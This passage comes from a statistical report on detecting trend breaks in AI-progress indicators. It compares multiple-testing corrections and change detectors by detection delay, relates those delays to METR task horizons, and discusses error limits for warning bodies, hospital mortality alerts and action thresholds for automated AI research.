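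They ran the method of Gandy and Lau at its normal 5% level and at a time-adjusted level of 0.05 ÷ 400. For the two Bayesian procedures, MD-FDR and posterior LFDR, they assumed that each series had a 50% chance of ever changing and that changes came after 100 readings on average. In the settings with changes, 50 of the 100 series shifted at the same time.

| Procedure | FDR, no changes | FDR, change at 101 | True alarms, change at 101 | FDR, change at 251 | True alarms, change at 251 |
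|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.05 | 2.1% | 1.98 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.07 | 2.0% | 1.06 |
| Gandy and Lau | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.18 | 81.6% | 0.61 |
| Gandy and Lau, time-adjusted | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.75 | 0.5% | 1.82 |
| MD-FDR | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.01 | 2.5% | 1.84 |
| Posterior LFDR | 94.9% | 69.5% | 0.40 | 91.9% | 0.10 |

When no series changed, the unadjusted method of Gandy and Lau had an FDR of about 91% at the first report, against about 3% for e-d-BH. At the fixed times 100, 200 and 400, the unadjusted method still met its guarantee, with FDRs of 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7%, all within sampling error of the 5% target. But a 5% chance of a false alarm on each date added up to a 91% chance of at least one in 400 readings. The other 9% of runs had no alarm.

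The time adjustment fixes this problem by dividing the error budget among the 400 dates, as Bonferroni divides it among tests. Its FDR was lower than that of e-d-BH with no changes and with the change at date 251, but slightly higher with the change at date 101. In both settings with changes, it found fewer of the real changes and took longer to find them. In runs with no report before the change, its first report came about 38 readings after the change, compared with 29 for e-d-BH.

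SHEREF also limits the FDR only at fixed dates, but its FDR at the first alarm was 5.9% in a separate run without changes. Its threshold rises with time, so late false alarms are rare. A body could reasonably use it even though no theorem covers reports made at the first alarm.

In the runs without changes, both Bayesian procedures were set up with the wrong assumption that half of the series would change, but only posterior LFDR failed. A stricter limit protected MD-FDR. For a single alarm among 100 series, MD-FDR requires the probability of no change to be at most 0.05%, while posterior LFDR allows up to 5%. When the researchers generated the changes from the assumed distribution, posterior LFDR kept its FDR at 3.8% and reported about 26 readings after the first change, twice as fast as e-d-BH.

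The experiment probably makes all six procedures look better than they would on a real dashboard, because each was given the exact size of the shift and the distribution of the noise. Even so, the first report under e-d-BH included only about two of the 50 series that had changed. When 10 had changed, it included 1.4, against 1.0 for e-d-Bonferroni. In a separate experiment that continued after the first report, e-d-BH identified 80% of the changed series sooner than e-d-Bonferroni. On a monthly dashboard, a horizon of 400 readings would last 33 years, and small shifts that take 30 or 40 readings to find would go unreported for about three years.

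## What each correction costs in detection delay

For the change detectors in the previous section, a simple rule gives the approximate price of a stricter threshold:

detection delay ≈ ln(threshold) ÷ information per reading

The information per reading is the average amount that one reading adds to the logarithm of the score after a break. For an upward shift of μ standard deviations of noise, a reading z adds μz − μ²/2. Readings average μ after the break, so the average gain is μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2. This is 0.5 a month for a shift of one standard deviation and 2 a month for a shift of two. For the score to reach 48,000, its logarithm must gain ln 48,000 = 10.8, which takes about 22 months at the smaller shift and 5.4 at the larger.

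### Why no detector does much better

The rule is also a lower limit. If a detector must run for at least γ months on average before its first false alarm, its worst-case average delay cannot be much below ln γ ÷ information once γ is large, according to Halme and Koivunen. Gary Lorden proved a bound of this kind in 1971, taking the worst case over both the break date and the readings before it. Tze Leung Lai derived the limit in 1998 for a milder criterion that averages over the earlier readings. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both reach the limit as γ grows. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation of a half-unit shift, the delay of both rose linearly with ln γ, by 8 readings per unit, which is 1 ÷ 0.125. Each tenfold increase in the ARL therefore added about 18 readings to the delay.

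The limit comes from comparing how likely the same data are with and without a break. After n months, the readings from a broken series are typically e^(n × information) times as likely under a break as under the old trend. A detector that usually raises an alarm on such readings will therefore also raise one on an unchanged series with a probability of at least roughly e^(−n × information). An average run length (ARL) of γ months between false alarms allows one in only about n/γ of such n-month periods, so n × information must be at least ln γ, ignoring smaller terms.

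Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove a similar limit for many independent series under an EOP limit of α on the false discovery rate. As α shrinks, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 2 × ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ μ², and both e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni reach it. Their proof compares two dashboards that differ only in whether a given series has changed. The other series behave the same on both, so they give no information about that change.

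This limit does not depend on the number of series K, but K still affects the delay in practice. The e-d-Bonferroni threshold is K ÷ α, and its logarithm is ln(1 ÷ α) + ln K. For the running dashboard, with a 5% budget over 60 months, these terms are 7.1 and 3.7, so about a third of the delay comes from correcting for 40 series. That share would fall below a tenth only if the average wait for a false alarm were more than 10¹⁴ months.

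### The rule against a simulation

Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how long each procedure took to flag 80% of the changed series at the same time. They used the same set-up as in their first-report experiment, with the shifts at reading 101. The separate charts in the first row account for the length of monitoring but not for the number of series. In the table, the number before each slash comes from the rule and the number after it comes from the simulation.

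| Procedure | Delay, 10 series changed | Delay, 50 series changed | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 72 / 61 | 72 / 68 | 97% |
| SHEREF | 86 / 77 | 72 / 68 | 6% |
| e-d-BH | 92 / 85 | 79 / 77 | 3% |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 109 / 104 | 109 / 112 | 3% |

The rule is within about 15% everywhere, partly because two errors offset each other. It leaves out the head start that a Shiryaev–Roberts score gets from adding up the evidence for every possible start date. It also gives the delay for a typical series, whereas flagging 80% of the changed series means waiting for some slow ones. The second error explains why separate charts and e-d-Bonferroni took longer with 50 changes than with 10, although their thresholds were the same. On average, the 40th fastest of 50 series is slightly slower than the eighth fastest of ten.

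Only the procedures that lower their thresholds as alarms accumulate detected changes faster when more series changed. When 50 series changed, e-d-BH needed 35 fewer readings than e-d-Bonferroni. After 50 readings, e-d-BH had flagged about 40% of the changed series, against about 13% for e-d-Bonferroni. SHEREF was even faster because its threshold rises with time and the change came early in the run.

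### Delays in months

The next table applies the rule to the running dashboard, which has 40 series and a 5% budget over 60 months. The e-d-BH row assumes that five series move together and all reach the lower threshold.

| Procedure | Threshold | Half-unit shift | One-unit shift | Two-unit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 1,200 | 57 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| e-d-BH, five series | 9,600 | 73 months | 18 months | 4.6 months |
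| e-d-Bonferroni | 48,000 | 86 months | 22 months | 5.4 months |

Correcting for 40 series lengthens the detection delay by ln 40 ÷ information, which is 7.4 months for a one-unit shift and 1.8 months for a two-unit shift. It also lowers the limit on the average number of false alarms in five quiet years from 2 to 0.05. If five series move together, e-d-BH removes a little under half of this added delay. Both corrected procedures would take longer than the five-year horizon to detect a half-unit shift.

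Any single delay can be much longer than the average. Under Dandapanthula and Ramdas's formula for the chance of detection after a given number of readings, e-d-Bonferroni needs up to 37 months to reach a 90% chance of detecting a one-unit shift, and up to 10 months for a two-unit shift.

These figures also assume that the analyst knows the direction and size of the shift. Averaging an upward and a downward score, as the running example requires, reduces the evidence by at most a factor of 2, which adds at most 1.4 months of delay for a one-unit shift. Under e-d-Bonferroni, a detector built for a one-unit shift takes 7.2 months to find a two-unit shift, compared with 5.4 months for a detector built for two units. The opposite mistake is worse, because a detector built for two units gains no evidence on average from a one-unit shift.

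Part of the delay comes from identifying which series changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their procedures with global detectors, which report only that something has changed. They used 50 series with shifts of 0.4 and tuned each method to an ARL of about 1,000 readings. One global detector, Sum-CUSUM, adds up the CUSUM scores of all the series.

| Series that changed | Sum-CUSUM | First alarm under e-d-BH |
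|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 37 readings | 44 readings |
| 25 of 50 | 8 readings | 27 readings |

A global detector is faster because the information from independent series adds up. If five of the dashboard's 40 series shift by one unit, together they carry 2.5 units of information a month instead of the 0.5 that one carries alone. There are 658,008 ways to choose five series out of 40, and allowing for all of them adds ln 658,008 = 13.4 to the 7.1 that the ARL requires, for a total of 20.5. The delay is then 20.5 ÷ 2.5, or about 8 months, compared with 18 months to identify all five. This gain depends on the noise being independent across series.

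### Testing each month afresh

A procedure that tests only the newest reading carries no score over from month to month, so its average wait is 1 ÷ the chance of detection in one month, assuming that the series stays at its new level and the noise is independent. The table gives the wait for a two-unit shift. The one-sided column is the fairer comparison with the detector delays above, and the two-sided column matches the running example.

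| Correction | Test level | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, rank five | 0.00625 | 3.2 months | 4.3 months |
| Bonferroni, each month | 0.00125 | 6.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Bonferroni, one year (480 tests) | 0.000104 | 23 months | 33 months |
| Bonferroni, five years (2,400 tests) | 0.000021 | 56 months | 83 months |
| LORD++ after a quiet year | 0.0000019 | 19 years | 29 years |

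The second row understates the delay, because the rank-five level applies only in a month when four other series also raise alarms. If five series have shifted by two units, detecting any given one of them takes about 4.8 months on average in a one-sided test. The last row assumes a fixed test level. In practice, alpha-death would keep lowering the level until some series raised an alarm, so the delay would be longer.

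Five-year Bonferroni and e-d-Bonferroni give comparable guarantees of at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 60 quiet months, but five-year Bonferroni takes 56 months to find a two-unit shift and e-d-Bonferroni takes 5.4. A stricter limit adds a fixed number of months to the delay of a detector such as e-d-Bonferroni, but it multiplies the wait for a fresh test such as Bonferroni. Making the limit ten times stricter adds 1.2 months to a detector's delay for a two-unit shift. Going from monthly to one-year Bonferroni, which is twelve times stricter, makes the fresh test wait three and a half times as long.

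For very large shifts, the difference disappears. A shift of five noise units usually triggers an alarm on the first reading with either method.

### When the growth rate changes

Many breaks in AI series are changes in growth rate, which push the series further from its old trend every month. If the deviation grows by s noise units a month, month j contributes (s × j)² ÷ 2 of information. The total after n months is roughly s² × n³ ÷ 6, so the delay grows only as the cube root of ln(threshold).

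In the earlier example, growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, which makes s about 0.97. The accumulated information is 6.6 after three months and 14.2 after four. Crossing the e-d-Bonferroni threshold requires 10.8, so the alarm typically comes in the fourth month. A fresh one-sided test at the five-year Bonferroni level takes about 4.5 months on average. Accumulating evidence saves little time here because the newest reading is always the furthest from the old trend and carries most of the evidence.

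Correction also adds less delay for this break. Uncorrected monthly tests took 2.3 months to detect it, so the full five-year correction adds about two months. The corrections add the most delay for small, steady shifts, which matter least if the analyst mainly fears a runaway acceleration. A slight change in growth rate still takes a long time to detect because s is small.

### What shortens the delay most

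The next table starts from e-d-Bonferroni and a one-unit shift, with a delay of 21.6 months, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | New delay | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Double the error budget, from 5% to 10% | 20.2 months | 1.4 |
| Monitor 10 series instead of 40 | 18.8 months | 2.8 |
| Shorten the horizon from five years to one | 18.3 months | 3.2 |
| Reduce the noise by 10% | 17.5 months | 4.1 |
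| Raise the error budget from 5% to 50% | 17.0 months | 4.6 |
| Take two independent readings a month | 11.5 months | 10.1 |
| Halve the noise | 5.4 months | 16.2 |

The error budget, the number of series and the horizon affect only the logarithm in the numerator. Noise affects the denominator, where it is squared because the information depends on the square of the shift relative to the noise. A 10% reduction in noise therefore saves almost as much time as raising the error budget tenfold. Adding series adds little delay. Going from 40 series to 80 delays the detection of a one-unit shift by 1.4 months.

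More frequent updates help only if they bring new measurements. If an analyst splits a month's data into four weekly readings, each is twice as noisy as the monthly figure and carries a quarter of the information. The total information is unchanged, but a threshold that counts weeks instead of months is slightly higher. Re-scoring the same model on the same questions every week adds even less, because the errors repeat.

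Detection takes longer with quarterly data. Epoch AI's chip sales series has one new reading every three months. If it shifts by two units, e-d-Bonferroni on a dashboard of 40 quarterly series needs about 4.8 readings, or 14.5 months, to detect the change. A monthly series with the same noise would need 5.4 months.

To halve the noise, an evaluator typically needs four times as many independent measurements, such as test tasks. Halving the noise cuts the detection delay by three quarters for a steady shift, but by only a little more than a third for a change in growth rate.

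### Delays against the pace of AI

Task horizons show how much AI capabilities can change during these delays. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

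| Detection delay | Doublings at 89 days each | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (separate charts, two units) | 1.2 | 2.3× |
| 5.4 months (e-d-Bonferroni, two units) | 1.8 | 3.6× |
| 14 months (separate charts, one unit) | 4.9 | 29× |
| 22 months (e-d-Bonferroni, one unit) | 7.4 | about 170× |

The horizon is one of the noisier series a dashboard could include. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark with few very long tasks, many of which have guessed human completion times. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. A shift of one standard deviation is therefore a permanent jump to almost twice the old trend line,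 and e-d-Bonferroni would need 22 independent monthly readings to confirm it.

An acceleration is easier to detect. Suppose the doubling time falls from 196 days, METR's figure for the whole series since 2019, to 89 days. With noise of 0.9 doublings, e-d-Bonferroni takes about 11 months to detect the change. By then the horizon has grown 14-fold, compared with a little over 3-fold under the old trend. This calculation assumes a new model with an independent error every month, which is more than METR's chart provides.

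In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded from the same wide interval that the recent acceleration might be real or "just a statistical artifact". The noise may not decrease by itself. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

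ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If it moved every model's horizon by the same factor, it would matter less for detection than its size suggests, because the whole trend line would shift without a break. The same error would look like a break if it entered the series partway through, for example when an evaluator replaced some of the tasks.

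Statistical delay is only part of the wait for a public warning. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November 2026, about 13 months after the speed-up it describes began. According to The Indian Express, the report followed an 11-week investigation, and unreleased internal models were behind the speed-up. No choice of threshold could have shortened the part of the delay when outsiders lacked the data.

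The average delay also understates the harm when damage compounds. At one doubling every 89 days, a detector that always takes 22 months lets the horizon grow about 180-fold. One that is equally likely to take 10 or 34 months has the same average delay but allows average growth of about 1,600-fold. Halme and Koivunen describe a criterion for such cases, introduced by H. Vincent Poor in 1998, that weights each further month of delay at a fixed multiple of the month before. The best detector under this criterion is CUSUM with a constant added to the logarithm of its score at every reading. For damage that doubles every 89 days, the constant is 0.24 a month. After a one-unit shift, the logarithm then gains 0.74 a month instead of 0.5. On an unchanged series it falls by only 0.26 a month instead of 0.5, so the analyst must raise the threshold to keep the same ARL.

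## Which error rate a warning body should control

A looser limit on false alarms shortens the detection delay, so a body that sets the limit is also deciding how many months of extra delay it will accept to avoid a false alarm. With a score threshold of 480, each of the 40 series on the example dashboard runs for at least 480 months on average before a false alarm, so the whole dashboard produces at most about one a year. The table applies the delay rule from the previous section to this and other limits.

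| False alarms allowed | Threshold | Delay, one-unit shift | Delay, two-unit shift | Break-even cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 48,000 | 22 months | 5.4 months | 800 months of delay |
| 1 in 5 years | 2,400 | 16 months | 3.9 months | 40 months |
| 1 a year | 480 | 12 months | 3.1 months | 8 months |
| 6 a year | 80 | 8.8 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months |
| 24 a year | 20 | 6.0 months | 1.5 months | 0.3 months |

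The last column assumes four breaks a year, all one-unit shifts, and counts every month of delay as equally harmful. Allowing 1% more false alarms shortens each delay by 0.02 months, which saves 0.08 months a year over four breaks. If the dashboard has one false alarm a year, the 1% increase adds 0.01 false alarms a year. The harm and benefit are therefore equal when one false alarm does as much harm as 8 months of delay.

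The top row is the limit used in the previous section, a 5% chance of any false alarm in five quiet years. A body that chooses this limit acts as if one false alarm did as much harm as learning of 100 breaks eight months late. Whether that is sensible depends on what action the alarm triggers.

### Matching the limit to the response

Suppose an alarm obliges AI companies to pause their training runs. A single false alarm is enough to cause an unnecessary pause and damage the body's credibility, and it matters little whether one series or ten raised it. The FWER suits this situation because it is the probability of at least one false alarm. Clinical trials commonly use it, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to the small number of hypotheses and to regulatory requirements. But the FWER does not measure missed breaks, and if AI capabilities are growing quickly, a long delay in detecting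 a break may do more damage than an unnecessary pause. An FWER limit also has to cover a fixed period, since a limit on an endless sequence of tests leads to alpha-death.

Many alarms lead to a smaller response, such as a check by staff. If the staff have time for six false alarms a year, the body can limit the PFER to that number and use a threshold of 80, which cuts the delay in detecting a one-unit shift from 22 months to about 9. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that the usual ARL describes only a dashboard on which nothing ever changes, so an ARL of two months is not an equivalent limit. Their PFER limit for e-d-Bonferroni holds whichever series have changed.

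The PFER can hide clusters of false alarms because it is an average. On the dashboard with 4 blocks of 10 identical series, the same threshold gives ten false alarms at once about every 20 months. Staff who expect one false alarm every two months would be overwhelmed, unless they recognise that all ten come from one block and check it once.

The FDR suits alarms that add items to a list for investigation. If a new generation of models moves 20 of the 40 series off their trends by the running example's standard amount, monthly Benjamini–Hochberg detects about 13 of them in the first month, compared with 7 under Bonferroni. Analysts then refit those trend lines, and an occasional unnecessary refit does little harm. Robertson and colleagues consider the FDR the default choice for most users.

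An FDR limit controls only the average false share, so a 5% limit allows a dashboard whose alarms are all correct in 19 years out of 20 and all false in the other. *False discovery exceedance* (FDX) addresses this by limiting the probability that the false share ever exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as 15%. Javanmard and Montanari include "ever" because a limit applied to each date separately could still let the share reach one half repeatedly.

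They showed the difference in a simulation of 1,000 tests, of which the first 100 had real effects. Alpha-investing kept the FDR below 5%, but the share of alarms that were false exceeded 15% in 13% of runs. Their remedy is a version of LORD that adds up the significance levels of all tests that raised no alarm and permanently stops testing when the total reaches a limit. When 0.5% to 4% of the tests had real effects, all at the start of the sequence, that share exceeded 15% in at most 2.8% of runs, and the procedure found 64% to 70% of the effects.

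The permanent stop is a serious drawback for a dashboard. For a 5% chance of exceeding 15%, the limit on the total is 0.0526. If the running dashboard raised one alarm at the end of each year, it would reach this limit early in the third year and could never raise another.

Robertson and colleagues recommend the FDX when there are few hypotheses or strong correlation, and both conditions apply to AI indicators. But when alarms are rare, controlling the FDX is almost the same as controlling the FWER. One false alarm among six or fewer makes the false share at least 17%, and the dashboard takes about three years to raise six alarms under monthly Benjamini–Hochberg. A body with so few alarms might as well control the FWER, which is easier to explain.

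The limits above usually apply on dates the body chooses in advance. A body that reports whenever an alarm sounds needs the EOP, which limits the error at any reporting time in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. A drawback is that the permitted error keeps growing. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also note that the EOP does not limit the actual share of false alarms in any single report.

A body with no planned end date has no natural horizon for an EOP budget, but it can state the limit as false alarms per year, as in the first column of the table. This PFER version of the EOP suits a dashboard with few breaks better than the FDR version does. When only one series has broken, both versions have the same threshold for that series, so the FDR version finds the break no sooner. The FDR version then lowers its threshold for the other series, which makes false alarms more likely.

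### Weak points of the false discovery rate

Adding series that are certain to raise an alarm makes Benjamini–Hochberg less strict for all the others. Suppose a body monitoring 40 series adds ten measures of AI use that left their old trends long ago. The level for the next alarm is then 11 × 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.011, almost nine times the previous 0.00125. If none of the original 40 series has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm among them rises from 5% to 36%. But the FDR falls from 5% to 4%, because the ten true alarms reduce the proportion of alarms that are false.

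This can happen by accident if analysts keep testing broken series against their old trends. Refitting the trend after each alarm or moving broken series to a separate list prevents it. Bonferroni doesn't have this problem, since adding series only makes its threshold stricter.

The FDR is also hard to interpret when there are few alarms. With fewer than 20 on record, one false alarm is enough to put the false share above 5%. Under monthly Benjamini–Hochberg, the dashboard raises about two alarms a year, so it needs about ten years to reach 20. Until then, critics can cite any false alarm as a breach of the target, and the body has too little data to show that the procedure is working as designed.

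### Which series form one family

Every correction depends on a *family*, the set of tests whose error rate it controls jointly. Suppose the p-value of 0.0021 from the earlier example belongs to one of ten benchmark series.

| Family | Bonferroni level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| The ten benchmark series this month | 0.005 | Yes |
| All 40 series this month | 0.00125 | No |
| All 40 series this year | 0.0001 | No |

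Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Authors' reply to 'Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs'*, argue that frequentist statistics, which judges a method by its error rate over hypothetical repetitions, cannot settle which tests to correct for together, because every possible collection seems equally valid within that framework. Someone applying the framework strictly could even ask one institute to correct for the tests on other institutes' dashboards.

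A practical approach is to group series by the decisions that follow from their alarms. If one committee meets whenever any of the 40 series raises an alarm, all 40 belong in one family of tests, covering the whole period for which the committee wants protection. If the compute series go to an export-control office and the employment series to a labour ministry, each office deals with its own false alarms and can have its own family.

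Splitting the dashboard into families increases the total number of false alarms. Four families of ten series, each with a monthly false-alarm limit of 5%, allow an average of 0.2 false alarms a month instead of 0.05. The body must choose the families before it sees the data, because otherwise it could pick whichever grouping produces the warning it wants.

### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that "No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons". According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, he objected that the corrections assume a "universal null hypothesis", which attributes findings to chance. He thought this hypothesis contradicts the principle that nature follows laws researchers can discover, and that corrections make researchers miss real associations.

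The running example supports his point about misses. Uncorrected monthly tests catch 3.2 of the year's four breaks on average, and a Bonferroni correction for the whole year reduces that to 0.6. Correction can also be a mistake when a miss is dangerous, as *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* illustrates with an airport metal detector. A false alarm leads to a short search, but a missed weapon could kill people, however many passengers are screened.

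Rothman's objection to the universal null hypothesis is weaker for a dashboard, because correction only requires that real breaks be rare, not that they never happen. Even with four real breaks a year, 88% of the uncorrected alarms are false. The comparison with a metal detector also fails in one respect, because a guard can resolve an alarm in a minute, but checking a trend break may take months of new data.

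In *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, Sjölander and Vansteelandt call Rothman's position extreme, but they still advise against formal adjustments and prefer informal judgement about how many tests lie behind a result. Greenland and Hofman (2019) reply in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that this may be defensible when an analysis has one focused question. A dashboard is used to answer 40 questions every month, and its readers usually see only the answers that look alarming.

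Both sides have a point. A warning body can publish every reading with its uncorrected p-value and the number of tests, so that researchers can follow up weak signals, and correct for multiple testing only in the warnings it issues in its own name.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, the probability of a break before seeing the data, and updates it with each reading. The analyst then compares the expected costs of raising an alarm and staying silent. Raising one is better when

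probability of a break > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the analyst should raise an alarm when the probability of a real problem is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If they do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. These thresholds assume that the analyst must decide now. If another reading is due next month, staying silent does less harm, so the threshold should be higher.

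The number of series does not appear in the formula. Breaks are rare, so the prior is low, and a low prior has most of the effect of a correction. Results for other series matter only if they are informative about this one, for example because the same model release affects both. Sjölander and Vansteelandt see this as the main advantage of the Bayesian approach, since it lets the analyst identify which other tests are relevant.

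The difficulty is choosing the prior. Consider a reading 2.8 standard deviations above the trend, which has a likelihood ratio of about 25.

| Assumed breaks a year, across 40 series | Probability of a break after the reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 12 | 39% |

With a threshold of 9%, the analyst raises an alarm under the second and third assumptions but not under the first. Nobody knows which assumption is right for AI indicators, and a company that wanted to avoid a warning would have reason to argue for the lowest.

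The first-report experiment showed that a wrong prior can badly distort posterior LFDR. The prior also affected how quickly the other Bayesian procedure, MD-FDR, reported a change. MD-FDR was faster than e-d-BH when the change came at reading 101 but slower when it came at reading 251. Dandapanthula and Ramdas explain that its prior gives a new change less and less probability as time passes. An AI dashboard would show the opposite pattern if breaks became more common as AI took over more research.

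A warning body can still use the Bayesian calculation to test its choices. The break-even column at the start of this section requires only a rough number of breaks a year, rather than a full prior, and shows what a chosen threshold implies about the harm of a false alarm.

### Weights, confirmation and global alarms

A body can give a larger share of its false alarm budget to the indicators that matter most. If ten key series get half of the budget in the top row of the first table, their threshold falls from 48,000 to 24,000 and the threshold for the other 30 rises to 72,000. The body then detects a one-unit shift about 1.4 months sooner in a key series and about 0.8 months later in the others.

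Ramdas and colleagues offer a version of the FDR in which the analyst gives each series a *penalty weight*. An alarm on a series with weight 4 counts as four alarms, whether true or false. Suppose a dashboard raises ten alarms, three of them false. If one of the false alarms has weight 4 and the rest have weight 1, the false share rises from 30% to 6 ÷ 13, or 46%. If one of the true alarms has weight 4 instead, the false share falls to 3 ÷ 13, or 23%.

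In Ramdas and colleagues' online procedure, testing the weight-4 series at a given level uses about four times as much alpha-wealth as testing an ordinary series, and an alarm can bring four times the reward. They warn that an analyst who overstates a series' importance will have less power in later tests. The weights also magnify the dilution problem, because a weight-4 series that is certain to alarm loosens the rule for the others four times as much as an ordinary one.

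Another remedy is to screen loosely and then apply a strict test to new data. Suppose the body sets a threshold of 80 for internal alarms, which produces at most about 30 false alarms in five years. It then runs one confirmation test for each alarm, at level 0.05 ÷ 30 = 0.0017, and publishes a warning only if the series passes. The chance of any false warning in five quiet years is at most 5%, the same as with a single threshold of 48,000. The confirmation test has to use new measurements because the old ones contain the noise that raised the alarm, so a record score that is still on the chart a month later does not count.

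This saves time only if the second measurement is more precise than the first. The table shows the total delay for a one-unit shift, with enough confirmation data for an 86% chance of passing.

| Method | Until internal alarm | Confirmation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 48,000 | | | 22 months |
| Screen, then ordinary monthly readings | 9 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| Screen, then readings with half the noise | 9 months | 4 months | 13 months |

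The body would need the extra test tasks for only about ten series a year (six false alarms and four real breaks), instead of for all 40 every month.

A single global alarm can be faster still, as the comparison with Sum-CUSUM showed. Suppose faster AI progress lifts all 40 series by half a noise unit. Each series alone would take about 86 months to reach 48,000. The average of the 40 readings is less than a sixth as noisy as one reading, so it is already 3.2 standard deviations above its trend in the first month.

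A global alarm gives the body little to act on, because officials who learn that something among 40 indicators has changed don't know whether to call a chip maker or a labour ministry. The global score also counts one change in the test questions as ten pieces of evidence if it moves ten benchmarks together. A global alarm is therefore better for prompting staff to examine every series than for warning the public.

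### Hospital mortality alerts in England

England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, already receives every alert from a large set of change detectors. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which is based at Imperial College London and has produced monthly alerts since 2007. It uses routine administrative data to follow deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and surgical procedures at acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's general hospitals.

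The national mortality surveillance system runs CUSUM charts, and its researchers assess each alert individually before sending it to the trust, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. This step is necessary because there are 12,200 charts for every hundred trusts. Even if each chart had a false alarm only once a century, there would be about ten a month. An alert leads to questions for the hospital, and the regulator decides whether to investigate. The system therefore works much like a loose screen followed by a second step in which people do the confirming.

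The best-known result came soon after the alerts started. According to the same paper, which the system's own developers wrote, the alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care and led to a series of inquiries. One success is little evidence of how many other alerts were justified. But the regulator's follow-up leaves a record that researchers can check, and Cecil and colleagues audited its investigations of a subset of alerts from 2011 to 2013. A body that monitors AI would need a similar record to find out how many of its alarms were false.

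### Action thresholds for AI indicators

AI companies now publish some of the indicators that a warning body would want. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, review the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI report on the automation of their own research, such as staff productivity and how often people have to intervene in AI systems' work. Neither company has proposed a value at which these metrics would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues raise the same problem with the metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed, since nobody has determined what value would show that the risk is excessive.

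Existing risk frameworks tie pauses and safeguards to evidence about individual models, mainly tests for dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment, rather than to breaks in a trend. Bodkin and colleagues also mention newer proposals, including capability checkpoints, caps on the compute used for capabilities research, and a compulsory wait before a new model may work on AI research.

Their own proposal is an audit with a fixed consequence. Independent auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of research, who must answer without AI assistance. If the staff do not understand the research well enough, its development stops until they do. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Running many audits also creates a multiple-testing problem. If a competent team had a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, 100 audits of competent teams a year would stop about five projects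 unnecessarily, so it makes sense to reserve the severe penalties for repeated failures.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their responses before an intelligence explosion begins, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. The options they list range from closer auditing to pausing specific AI research workloads. A warning body could set a separate error limit for each response. It could accept six false alarms a year if an alarm only leads it to ask the company for an explanation. For public warnings, it could require confirmation on new data and allow a 5% chance of issuing any false warning in five years. A pause would justify a limit at least as strict, preferably met through better measurements, since waiting 22 months for certainty could defeat the purpose of pausing.

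Some researchers doubt that thresholds of this kind can work at all. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers were sceptical that effective red lines could be defined for it, and one argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the risk that motivated it. A limit on capital share would have this problem, because a rise in chip prices alone can push that share up.
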